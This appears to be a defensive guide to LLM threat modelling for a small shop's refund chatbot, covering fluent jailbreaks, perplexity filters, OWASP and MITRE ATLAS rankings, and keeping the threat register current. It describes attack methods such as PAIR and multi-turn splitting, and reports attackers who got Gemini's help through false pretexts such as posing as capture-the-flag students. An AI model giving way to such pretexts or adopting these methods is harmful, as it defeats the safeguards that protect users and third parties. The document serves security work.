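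### Fluent attacks from 2023 to now

Fluent jailbreaks existed before the perplexity filter. Alon and Kamfonas took their hand-written examples from a public collection of 79 prompts for GPT-4. In October 2023, within two months of their paper, researchers published three automated fluent attacks, PAIR and two separate methods named AutoDAN. By the end of that month, an attacker could automatically produce readable jailbreaks with or without access to a model's weights.

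At first, making suffixes readable seemed to weaken the attacks. Yi and colleagues note that AutoDAN, which produces readable suffixes, reached a success rate of at most 35% on Llama-2-chat, a model with strong safety training. GCG's creators had reported 84% on the 7B version. Attacks that have a language model write the whole prompt avoid this problem because they start from fluent text.

Attack methods have since become more varied. In 2024, researchers automated multi-turn conversations. In 2025, *LatentBreak* replaced a few words of a request with synonyms chosen by looking at the model's internal activity. By 2026, researchers were training attacker models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for prompts that work. Attack papers now include a perplexity filter almost as a formality. Adding one changed the reported success rates by at most half a percentage point in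 *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026) and *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026).

These researchers all wanted to show that their attacks evade defences, and they chose the thresholds themselves. But the defence papers, Google DeepMind's tests and the definition of perplexity also support the conclusion that perplexity filters can miss fluent attacks.

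### How much of the attack traffic a filter covers

A detection rate for one class of attack says little about protection overall. The share of all attacks that a filter flags is the sum, over the classes, of each class's share of the traffic multiplied by the filter's detection rate for that class. Suppose suffix attacks are 10% of the attacks on a product, the filter catches 98% of them, and it flags no fluent attacks:

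0.10 × 98% + 0.90 × 0% = 9.8%

Suppose a filter catches only suffix attacks, and its documentation reports 98% detection. If suffix attacks make up 10% of all attacks, the filter flags 9.8% of the total and misses more than nine in ten. It would flag 49% if suffix attacks were half of the total, and just under 1% if they were 1%. With the 38% detection rate for GCG from Zhang and Hu's comparison, the 9.8% would fall to 3.8%.

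If NVIDIA's length rule caught 31.19% of the fluent attacks, as it did with the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's datasets, both rules together would flag about 38% of all attacks. But the length rule would also raise false alarms, and short refund claims would still pass. For the shop's most likely attacker, the suffix share is probably close to zero, so the coverage is too.

The filter can also change the shares. An attacker whose suffix fails can easily try a sentence next, so suffixes become a smaller share of the attacks that matter. Flagging an attack also doesn't always prevent a loss. In the same comparison, GCG succeeded on only 13% of requests against Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a filter and 10% with one, so most of the attacks the filter caught would have failed anyway.

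### The case for keeping the filter

A perplexity filter is still worth having for many deployers. It needs one pass through a small model. When NVIDIA ran the filter in its own container, it took an average of 115 milliseconds per message on a graphics processor and about two seconds on an ordinary processor, a delay customers would notice. A company that runs its own model may need almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the necessary probabilities, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out. The shop rents its model, so it would need to run a separate one for scoring.

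The prefix and suffix rule also has a false positive rate of only 0.04% on English text, so the shop would wrongly flag about eight conversations a day. The rule would stop most people who paste in an old suffix from the internet, whether or not the supplier has trained the model against it.

The filter makes attacks harder even when it doesn't stop them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) requires every attack to look like natural text and counts the computing power each attack uses. It measures naturalness with an N-gram model, which estimates how likely a word is from how often short word sequences appear in a large collection of text. Unlike a score from GPT-2, this measure doesn't depend on the quirks of one neural network, and a person can see which word sequences made a prompt look unusual.

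Once the researchers adapted well-known attacks to meet this condition, the attacks succeeded less often on modern safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported. The filter had little effect on attacks that were fluent by design. The adapted optimisation attacks still did better than attacks written by a language model, so deployers shouldn't assume that a fluency requirement makes optimisation useless. A deployer that runs a good filter can reasonably lower the success rate it records for ordinary suffix attacks, but should leave its figures for fluent attacks unchanged.

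Jain and colleagues also argue that, because GCG's creators used 513,000 model evaluations to make their strings, a defence that multiplies the computation required has some value even if a determined attacker can beat it. This argument is weaker for the shop, because its attackers don't need to optimise anything.

Jain and colleagues' filter flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions on average, depending on the version, which they considered too many to reject. They suggest that a deployer could instead send flagged messages to a slower check or use them to find malicious users. If one of the shop's customers sends three messages with gibberish endings, an employee should probably look at the account, even if none of them worked. The refund eligibility check and the €50 cap work equally well whether an attack uses gibberish or fluent text.

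### Signs that a document has missed fluent attacks

Some practitioner documents do distinguish fluent attacks from incoherent ones. In November 2025, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, published a guide for developers and IT managers (Paganini, 2025, *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*). According to ayedo's *BSI*, a vendor's summary, the guide separates attacks that use coherent text from those that use incoherent text. Readers can then check which kind each defence stops.

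The following signs suggest that a guide, a filter's documentation or a company's own threat model has overlooked fluent attacks:

- Its only example of an automated attack ends in gibberish. Such a document may treat fluent jailbreaks as something people write by hand, which stopped being true in October 2023.
- It describes high perplexity as a feature of jailbreaks in general. NVIDIA's documentation does this on the same page as a rule that flags low perplexity.
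- It gives a detection rate without naming the attacks behind it. "Detects 98% of jailbreaks" and "detects 49 of 50 GCG prompts" can describe the same experiment.
- It lists a perplexity threshold without the scoring model or the date. Nobody can then tell which attacks the threshold was meant to catch, or reproduce the scores.
- It counts the filter as a defence against PAIR, role-play or multi-turn conversations. The person who wrote the entry may have matched the word "jailbreak" in two places without checking what the attack's text looks like.
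- Its tests check that the filter blocks a suffix and passes a greeting. The shop could add a polite, well-spelled lie about a missing parcel, which would show within a minute whether the filter has any bearing on its main risk.

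## How to weigh research attacks against recorded incidents

The shop could spend its next month of security work on suffix attacks, which researchers have measured many times, or on false refund claims, which customers are probably making already. If two attacks would do similar damage, one shown only in a paper should usually not rank above one that people have used. But incident records have large gaps, and the best-known attempt to combine them with expert opinion shows how hard those gaps are to interpret.

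### The 2026 OWASP ranking

OWASP based its earlier lists of risks for language-model applications on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, it also checked the practitioners' vote against recorded incidents (OWASP, 2026). The project's leaders collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to ReversingLabs, a security company. They built classifiers to process the records and found that 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort by type of risk.

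The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The leaders kept the incident weight low so that one noisy year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. A quarter is still enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident record differ widely.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text in a gift message changes what the assistant does |
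| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The assistant reveals a customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The refund tool can pay out more than it needs to |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The shop installs a compromised model or add-on |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone tampers with the data behind the assistant |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Someone runs up the shop's bill for the model |
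| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a returns policy |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | A customer extracts the system prompt or tool descriptions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A document search returns another customer's file |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The website runs code contained in a reply |

On 12 August, more than a week after the new list appeared, OWASP's landing page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest (Eric, 2026, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*). A deployer who relied on that page could easily have copied the old order.

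The rankings by practitioner vote and by recorded incidents differed most on misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the list. Misinformation rose two places on the list. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone.

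A weighted average of the two rankings would not have kept prompt injection first. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incidents, so it would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where the vote and the data fully agree. If that means it ranked second in both, it would have scored 2 and led the list. In that case, OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, perhaps scores that gave prompt injection a large lead, or adjusted the order by judgement.

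Some of the 7,714 incidents may be research findings, because vulnerability databases record flaws, and researchers often report a flaw before any attacker uses it. If so, the quarter of the ranking based on incidents isn't purely evidence of harm.

Counts also depend on where people look. When one category rose in OWASP's 2013 list of web risks, OWASP wrote in the release notes that this was probably "because this area is being looked at harder". Miessler, in *OWASP Top 10 lists are art not science*, argues more broadly that the data vendors submit to OWASP is highly skewed by their business and by the flaws their staff know how to find. The 2026 incidents came from public databases, but the people who file those records also have specialities and blind spots.

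### Does good defence explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the shortage of prompt injection cases to good defence. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", it writes, in a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes. This may be right, but the same argument could justify a high ranking for any risk with few recorded incidents. If a high count is evidence that a threat is serious and a low count is evidence that defenders are holding it off, no count could lower the threat's ranking.

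Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers try one kind of attack 100,000 times and succeed 0.1% of the time, and try another kind 200 times and succeed half the time. Each kind succeeds 100 times, and if one success in ten becomes public, each adds ten cases to the record. But deployers that relaxed their defences against the first kind could face thousands of successful attacks, whereas attackers rarely try the second. Someone has to count the failed attempts to tell the two kinds apart.

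Logs of blocked attempts would therefore be the most direct evidence for OWASP's explanation. Comparing deployers would help too, since applications with weak defences should suffer more injections than similar applications with strong ones. Researchers could also set up decoy assistants with no defences and record how often anyone attacks them.

Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route, so they offer a way to test whether good defence explains the low number of recorded incidents. If many attackers want to use injection and only good defence stops them, incidents through this route should be growing. If few are recorded there as well, either few attackers are trying or few victims are noticing and reporting the attacks.

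The record may also contain injections labeled as other risks. OWASP's diagram, as Eric describes it, divides the risks into ways into a system, amplifiers that make an attack worse, and final impacts. When an injection makes the shop's assistant reveal an address, the injection is the way in and the disclosure is the impact. A classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure. A person could check for this by reading a few hundred records and noting how each incident began.

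Invicti and ReversingLabs give no figures for blocked attempts or for defended and undefended applications, so OWASP's explanation is plausible but unproven. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told ReversingLabs that injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, limits on what an application can do, rather than defences in the model, are probably keeping the count low. A deployer without those limits would be wrong to find the low count reassuring.

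### The case for starting with incidents

Security researchers can spend years on attacks that criminals don't need. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) use the case of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. A 2013 paper made the subject famous, and more than 7,700 of the works that cite it deal with adversarial examples in image classification. Yet they note a "striking absence" of documented cases in which a malicious actor used gradient-based examples to cause harm in a production system. People who try to fool vision systems usually do something much simpler, such as wearing a mask.

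GCG also uses gradients to build its suffixes, so this history is a reason for the shop to doubt that its customers will use such suffixes. It is only an analogy, because most of the earlier research was on images, and a suffix is much easier to copy and paste than an altered photograph.

Phishing is another example. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many people expected language models to produce a wave of fraudulent emails. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's phishing count fell suddenly that spring, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave out free web domains. This suggests scammers had been short of domains rather than well-written emails. Some may prefer bad writing, because an obviously suspicious email deters everyone except the most gullible recipients.

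Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that a model's success at a harmful task is only one part of the risk. Attackers also have to want to use the method, which is more likely if it saves money, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill or gets past existing defences. For a customer who wants an undeserved €50 refund, a gibberish suffix does poorly on nearly all of these criteria, while a lie about a missing parcel is free and looks like an ordinary complaint.

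The phishing figures stop in 2024, and the researchers accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. The lack of documented adversarial examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because a victim may mistake an attack for an ordinary model error.

### What incident records miss

Incident records can go out of date quickly when attackers change their methods. In early 2026, Google's threat intelligence group had not seen state-backed attackers or influence operations gain breakthrough capabilities from AI, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. By September, it warned that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. In November, Google's *Outpace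 automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks, and the full report that day was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

A threat model written in February from observed cases alone would have needed a major revision by the end of the year. These reports are useful evidence of how quickly a reassuring record can go out of date. They are little help in estimating how often anyone attacks a shop's chatbot, because they mostly concern attackers who use AI as a tool.

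Many incidents also never enter a public record. If a customer talks the shop's assistant into an undeserved refund, the payment looks like any other refund in the accounts. An employee might find it months later, but the shop would have little reason to tell anyone. New reporting laws may not help much. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products. But Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems...* that this duty is not aimed at excessive agency. An assistant with too much authority can cause a loss even if its software works as designed.

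Old incidents are least useful for new kinds of product. Jeremy London, an engineering director at Keeper Security, told ReversingLabs that most language-model applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP's list began, but agents with memory and access to tools were normal by 2026. If the shop gives its assistant a refund tool next week, the shop can learn very little about the new risk from years of incidents involving chatbots that could only talk. A red-team test, in which people attack the system with its owner's permission, would be much better evidence, even though no real attacker has targeted the system yet.

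### Jailbreaks that attackers have used

The jailbreaks in Google's reports are mostly false stories told in ordinary language. In 2025, Google found attackers posing as cybersecurity researchers, or as students in "capture-the-flag" competitions, where contestants practise breaking into systems. Google describes one attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and got a refusal. The attacker then claimed to be in such a competition and got useful help. The attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks, including in requests that supported phishing.

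More capable attackers use similar methods. In a May 2026 report, which traeai reposted, Google describes groups linked to China and North Korea that began their search for software flaws with persona-driven jailbreaks, in which the attacker gives the model an expert role to play. Other attackers can buy access to a model that someone else has already jailbroken. In February, Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to run its own model, relied partly on jailbroken commercial ones.

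Google's findings in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) come mainly from investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, from activity on Gemini, and from the threat group's own research. Gemini is especially useful because Google can see failed attempts there, which public incident databases usually omit. An unreadable suffix would also stand out in Gemini's records, so the prominence of pretexts in Google's findings is some evidence that attackers on Gemini prefer ordinary language.

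Google's sample is not representative, though. Google knows most about its own model and the clients that hire it, and it can report only the pretexts it detected. If someone poses as a student convincingly enough, Google will take them for a real one. Its investigators also look mainly for spies and serious criminals, not for customers who lie about a parcel.

The evidence is less direct for instructions hidden in material that a model reads. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns in a change list that some adversaries may use invisible characters to conceal prompt injections in emails or documents. The shop's assistant reads product descriptions from outside sellers, so the warning is relevant, but it doesn't show how many such attacks have occurred.

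### MITRE's maturity levels

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps these kinds of evidence separate by assigning a maturity level to each technique in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the levels by the best evidence that a technique works. The right-hand column applies them to the shop.

| Level | Evidence | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
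| Feasible | Someone has shown that it works in a research or academic setting | A suffix gets past the bare model in a laboratory |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system | An employee gets an undeserved refund from the test copy |
| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real-world incident | A customer gets one from the live assistant |

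Users of ATLAS can filter its techniques by level to separate emerging threats from mature ones, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. The levels have an advantage over a weighted score because they show the type of evidence for each technique. A score of 6 could come from strong research and no incidents, or from moderate amounts of both.

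A technique's label may not apply to all its subtypes. In unofficial copies of ATLAS from spring 2026, insidejob lists *LLM Prompt Injection* as Realized, but PromptRiskDB lists one of its subtypes, indirect prompt injection, as only Demonstrated. If the shop used the broader label, it would overstate the evidence for attacks that hide instructions in product descriptions.

insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak* has the level Demonstrated, even though Google has watched real attackers jailbreak Gemini. The label may simply be behind the evidence. Another possibility is that MITRE reserves Realized for incidents that target an AI system, and Google's attackers mostly used Gemini as a tool against someone else. The same page also explains Demonstrated as meaning "research or controlled environments", which blurs MITRE's distinction between a laboratory result and a test on a realistic system.

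A maturity level doesn't give a frequency either. By MITRE's definition, one real incident is enough for Realized, and an attack that worked in 2023 would still qualify even if it failed against every current model. The shop should therefore list the level alongside the attack success rate and the date.

### A worked ranking for the shop

The following scores are invented, and the calculation is illustrative, not OWASP's formula. The shop scores each of three threats from 0 to 10 on the strength of the research evidence and on recorded incidents. It then combines the scores in two ways.

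| Threat | Research | Incidents | 75% research, 25% incidents | 25% research, 75% incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix | 8 | 0 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Hidden instruction in a product description | 7 | 4 | 6.25 | 4.75 |
| False refund claim in ordinary language | 4 | 9 | 5.25 | 7.75 |

The false refund claim ranks first whenever research has less than 62.5% of the weight, and the suffix ranks first only when research has more than 80%. Nobody has recorded an attacker using the suffix, so it ranks last when most of the weight is on incidents. The shop can't tell from the scores which weight is correct.

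Better evidence would help more than a long argument about weights. The suffix attack's research score of 8 reflects tests on other models, some of them from 2023. Suppose the shop tries suffixes on its own test copy, they fail in all 50 trials, and the shop cuts the research score to 1. The attack's totals then fall to 0.75 and 0.25, which puts it last under both weightings.

The order of the other two depends partly on how much harm each could do, which the scores omit. A false claim costs the shop at most €50, while a hidden instruction could expose a stranger's address, so the shop could reasonably put the hidden instruction first despite its shorter record of real use.

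For false claims, the shop also has better incident data than any public database. It can compare a sample of refunds with delivery records and count how many it should not have paid. It should also count the claims the assistant refused. The defences are probably working if the shop finds hundreds of refused claims and few bad refunds. If it finds hardly any false claims at all, it has probably ranked the threat too high.

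## How to record, re-test and retire threat-model entries

A ranking like the shop's is useful only while someone keeps its evidence up to date. The closest thing to an official procedure for this is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from ETSI, one of the EU's recognised standards bodies. Some of it is for "system operators" (roughly, deployers) and some is for developers, who include anyone who adapts a model or system, and the shop could well count as both.

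ETSI requires both groups to analyse the threats to their systems, and to deal with new risks whenever they add or change a setting. It also recommends regular reviews of the threat model, but sets no interval and doesn't list what an entry should contain. The record fields, triage for new papers and expiry rules suggested here are one way to fill those gaps.

### What to record

Each field in the table guards against a particular way for an entry to go out of date.

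| Field | What to write | What people may miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who can do what to which part of the product | The product has lost that part or gained a new one |
| Source and date | The original paper or test, and when the experiment ran | The number is years older than the document it came from |
| Model snapshot | The exact identifier, the system prompt version and the settings | The supplier has moved the product name to another model |
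| Access | Weights, scores or queries, and through which interface | Attackers no longer need the access that made the attack hard |
| Attempt budget | The number of tries per request | A changed rate limit gives customers more tries |
| Judge | Who or what decided, with the error rate if known | Two tests used different judges, so their rates don't compare |
| Defences present | Every filter, check and cap in force during the test | Someone has since changed or removed one of them |
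| Own re-test | Successes, trials, interval and date | Nobody has tried the attack on this product |
| Owner | One named person | The only employee who understood the entry has left |
| Review date | A date, and the events that bring it forward | Nobody has looked at the entry for two years |

A deployer that can't fill in a field should write "unknown" instead of leaving it blank. A success rate whose judge and attempt budget are unknown can still show that an attack once worked, but nobody should use it to estimate losses.

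The supplier may be able to help with some of these fields. ETSI recommends that developers log changes to system prompts and other configuration, and document guardrails, likely failures and a suggested review frequency. Because these are only recommendations, the shop may have to ask for the log and documentation in its contract.

Each entry also needs a status. An entry is current if its evidence describes the product as it runs today. It is stale if the threat still exists but nobody can confirm that the success rate still holds. The shop should retire an entry only when the threat is gone, for example because the assistant can no longer issue refunds. A test in which every attack failed is not enough to retire an entry, since the next snapshot could bring the weakness back.

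Retired entries should stay on file with the reason for their retirement, because they may need to be restored. In October 2026, MITRE had to restore a technique for attacking mobile phones to ATT&CK, its catalogue of techniques that attackers use against computer systems in general. The technique had last appeared in version 11, nine versions earlier.

When an entry goes out of date, the shop should withdraw the number but keep the defence. Suffix attacks may be failing because of the filter, and if so, they would work again without it. The shop can check by running the same attacks on its test copy with the filter on and then off.

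### What to watch

A small company can't follow everything that researchers and security firms publish. The table ranks five kinds of source by how much weight a deployer should give them, though the order is a matter of judgement. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, usually including results from the developer's own safety tests.

| Source | Pace | What it is good for | Main weakness |
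|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's notices and system cards | With each model or change | Finding out that the snapshot or its safeguards have changed | The developer chooses the tests of its own model |
| MITRE's ATLAS | Monthly | New attack techniques and case studies | It gives no success rates |
| Benchmark versions, such as MLCommons' | Irregular | Comparing models on known attacks | The tests leave out the deployer's product |
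| OWASP's top ten | About 20 months between the last two editions | Checking for whole categories the threat model lacks | It is slow, and its numbering changes |
| New papers | Daily | The earliest warning | Most have no bearing on any one product |

MITRE now updates ATLAS much more often. It lists three updates for 2024, in January, March and October, but Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about AI agents, bringing the total to 112. A shop that has just given its assistant a refund tool would want to read that list, but a shop whose chatbot can only talk could skip most of it.

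A new benchmark version can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Maple and colleagues describe three stages of the MLCommons benchmark. Version 0.5 introduced the comparison between plain and disguised requests, version 0.7 developed the method but wasn't a benchmark release, and version 1.0 was the first complete run. They plan to change the human labelling and the choice of models for version 1.1. The shop should therefore record the version with any score it copies, and shouldn't treat a difference in scores between versions as a change in the model.

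### Three questions for a new paper

Most attack papers report a better success rate for a known kind of attack on models the deployer doesn't use. The shop can file these without acting on them. A paper deserves more time if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Does it add a class of attack that the threat model lacks?
2. Does it lower the access, skill or money that a listed attack needs?
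3. Does it break an assumption behind a defence the deployer relies on?

A paper on instructions hidden in photographs would add a class if customers could send the assistant pictures of damaged goods. If the assistant takes only text, the shop should check that image input is off before setting the paper aside, because many models accept images even when the deployer doesn't use that feature. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from such superfluous functions, and gives the example of a multi-modal model used for only one type of input.

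The second question can flag even a paper that reports no new kind of attack. For example, Fang and colleagues used agents to turn papers into working code, and such agents let people carry out listed attacks that they could not have programmed themselves.

To answer the third question, the shop must know what each of its defences assumes. Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption behind each of the six defences in their audit, predicted what would happen if fluent attacks violated it, and then tested the prediction. The table gives three of the results besides the one for perplexity filtering.

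| Defence | Assumption | Result on fluent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a message with random character changes and takes a majority vote | Small changes to the text break the attack | The average success rate rose by about two percentage points |
| Erase-and-Check, which deletes text from the end of a message and checks what remains | The harmful part is a short ending | The success rate was 13.16% whether it deleted a tenth of the message or half |
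| Sequential monitor, which adds up suspicion over a conversation | Harmful conversations look more suspicious as they go on | It flagged 12.1% of successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of other conversations |

The monitor was more likely to flag a conversation without a successful jailbreak than one with. It may have done worse than its inventors' version because their paper left out the rule for adding up suspicion, so Pratap and colleagues had to choose one. The inventors reported that their version stopped 93% of attacks on their own benchmark, where the separate steps of an attack looked more suspicious.

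On one model, Phi-4, the SmoothLLM defence raised the number of successful attacks from 24 in 100 to 38. This was the largest increase among many comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated it. Pratap and colleagues recommend that deployers check whether a defence makes things worse. This is still good advice, because most tests of a new filter are designed only to detect improvement.

The shop could write a line like this beside each of its own defences. The prefix and suffix rule might have "assumes that the attack contains gibberish", and the refund tool's eligibility check might have "assumes that the delivery records are right". An employee could then compare a new paper with these lines in a few minutes.

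### Pinned versions and automatic updates

An entry that cites a catalogue should name the edition as well as the code, because a code's meaning can change between editions. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells red-team testing software, LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. If the shop filed its refund tool under "LLM06" last year, a new employee who looks up the code today will find advice about limiting what the model costs to run.

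OWASP has dealt with the same problem in its references to other catalogues. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition replaces the links in each entry with one appendix, which maps all ten risks to nine frameworks at stated versions. The mappings will stay correct for those versions, but they are already becoming outdated. On 13 October, about ten weeks after OWASP's list came out, MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK, which added AI-focused techniques.

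A reference pinned to a specific edition can already be out of date when it is published. ETSI's standard cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which NIST had replaced in March 2025, nine months before the standard came out. Under the standard's rules, a reference that names an edition means only that edition, while one that doesn't means the latest, so anyone who follows the reference as written will read the older taxonomy.

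Automatic updates avoid this lag but can change an entry's meaning without anyone deciding to change it. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed the ATLAS technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". An automatically updated register would show the new name, which could cover any tool an agent uses, but nobody would have checked whether the shop's old entry, test and defences fitted the broader description.

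Software can list the differences between framework releases and leave a person to decide what to do about them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Sync* is a set of tools for projects tied to one release of ATT&CK. These projects fall behind twice a year, when MITRE publishes a new release. Users choose their current version and the one they want to move to, and get a detailed list of the changes. MITRE ATLAS keeps its own copy of the tool's code and publishes its data in a machine-readable format, so a deployer with a programmer available could probably compare releases of ATLAS's data on AI attacks in the same way.

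The shop should therefore pin every reference and have software report new versions, but let the owner of each entry decide what to change. It should treat its model the same way, pinning a snapshot so that it controls when to switch, until the supplier retires that snapshot. ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned APIs and early access to new models, so that operators can evaluate a change before it reaches their customers.

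### Events that force a review

A review date is a backstop for changes nobody noticed. The events in the table should bring the review forward.

| Event | What the shop should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a snapshot the shop wants, or retires the current one | Run every test before switching | ETSI requires operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
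| Someone changes a guardrail, a threshold or the system prompt | Run the fixed tests and review each entry that lists the changed part | ETSI requires deployers to address the risks of new or changed settings |
| The assistant gets a new tool or permission | Write the new entries, then test them before launch | ETSI requires a risk assessment of permissions, and no more of them than the system needs |
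| A paper or catalogue adds a relevant class of attack | Add an entry and try the attack on the test copy | Suggestion |
| An attack succeeds, at the shop or at a similar company | Find out which entry should have covered it, and correct that entry | Suggestion; ETSI requires logs that support investigations |

ETSI's rule on settings is broad, but it doesn't require a full re-test after every change, which would be excessive if the shop rewords its system prompt twice a week. A sensible compromise is to run the automated tests after every change and call in human testers when the model, tools or permissions change.

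Incidents at other companies can also reveal gaps. After incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts without continuous human oversight, MITRE's researchers mapped the events to techniques in ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that they found new techniques and identified "chokepoints", the steps on which attackers rely. A defence at a chokepoint covers every attack that has to pass through it. At the shop, the refund tool is a chokepoint for any attack aimed at money.

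Some changes happen without a visible event, such as when a supplier adjusts its own filters without telling anyone. ETSI recommends that operators monitor their systems for both sudden and gradual changes in behaviour. The shop could run a small part of its fixed test set every week and do a full review if the results clearly change.

### Fixed tests and fresh attacks

A regression set is a fixed set of tests that software engineers run after every change. The shop's set should include old attacks, plain false claims, and honest claims that the assistant ought to accept. Without the honest claims, a filter that blocked every customer would get a perfect score.

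NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared known and new attacks in experiments on agent hijacking, a kind of indirect prompt injection in which planted text makes an AI agent work for an attacker. It concluded that evaluations have to adapt, because a system that withstands known attacks may have other weaknesses.

*Red-Teaming AI Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that known baseline attacks succeeded 11% of the time against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while attacks that testers had refined against it succeeded 81% of the time. A deployer that ran only the baseline attacks would have reported 11% and thought the agent fairly safe. The model dates from 2024, so neither rate is strong evidence about a current one.

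Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers tried each attack several times. tianpan.co instead describes 57% as a rate that some high-consequence tasks exceeded. Because these accounts differ, a deployer that wants to use the figure should check NIST's own page and cite it in the source field.

A regression set also needs more than one form of attack. Pratap and colleagues' single-message results did not predict how a model would do when they split a request over four turns. DeepSeek-r1 and OLMo-3.1 were among the models that resisted all 100 single messages, so a deployer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. In the multi-turn conversations, OLMo-3.1 gave way in only 5%, while DeepSeek-r1 gave way in 75.7% even with the monitor running.

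A practical approach is to automate the regression set and have staff work on new attacks. Once someone has written the fixed tests, a script can run them with little effort. Staff who repeat old attacks by hand have less time to think of new ones.

It is harder to decide when to stop looking for new attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues, writing about the environments in which researchers test AI agents, suggest using money as a rough measure of security. They would treat an environment as effectively secure if an agent had spent, say, $10,000 without breaking it. The shop could set a budget in the same way, but €50 would be far too low. People can reuse wording that works, so the budget should reflect the total they could take before the shop noticed.

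One employee's failure to break the assistant is also weak evidence. NIST helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, or about 600 attempts per person. An employee might manage 50 in an afternoon. ETSI recommends independent security testers, who would at least bring ideas that the shop's own staff have not had.

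When a new attack succeeds, the shop should fix the weakness and add the attack to the regression set, leaving a core of older tests unchanged. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare this updating with a consumer price index, where statisticians update the basket of goods as people's shopping changes. The shop should also avoid adding a sentence to the system prompt for every test the assistant fails. The score would improve, but perhaps only because the prompt now describes the test.

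### One entry, before and after

Suppose the shop's register contains a line that reads "Jailbreaks bypass the chatbot: 90% (2023)". Nobody at the shop can tell whether the figure is GCG's 86.6% on GPT-3.5, rounded up, or comes from another paper.

The shop writes 300 false refund claims and tries each one up to five times on the test copy, because its rate limit allows a customer five tries an hour. It counts a claim as successful only if the refund tool pays out. Six of the 300 succeed. The figures in this example are invented.

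| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Jailbreaks bypass the chatbot | A logged-in customer gets a refund on an order that doesn't qualify |
| Success rate | 90% | 2% (6 of 300), with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 4.3% |
| Source and date | "2023" | The shop's own test, 1 December 2026 |
| Model snapshot | Unknown | The identifier the API returned, system prompt version 14, default settings |
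| Access | Unknown | A customer account and the chat window |
| Attempt budget | Unknown | Up to five tries per claim |
| Judge | Unknown | The refund log of the test copy |
| Defences present | Unknown | The supplier's filters, the shop's guardrail, the eligibility check and the €50 cap |
| Owner | "Security" | The engineer who maintains the refund tool |
| Review date | None | 1 March 2027, or the first event that forces a review |

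The interval comes from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook method when a rate is close to zero:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

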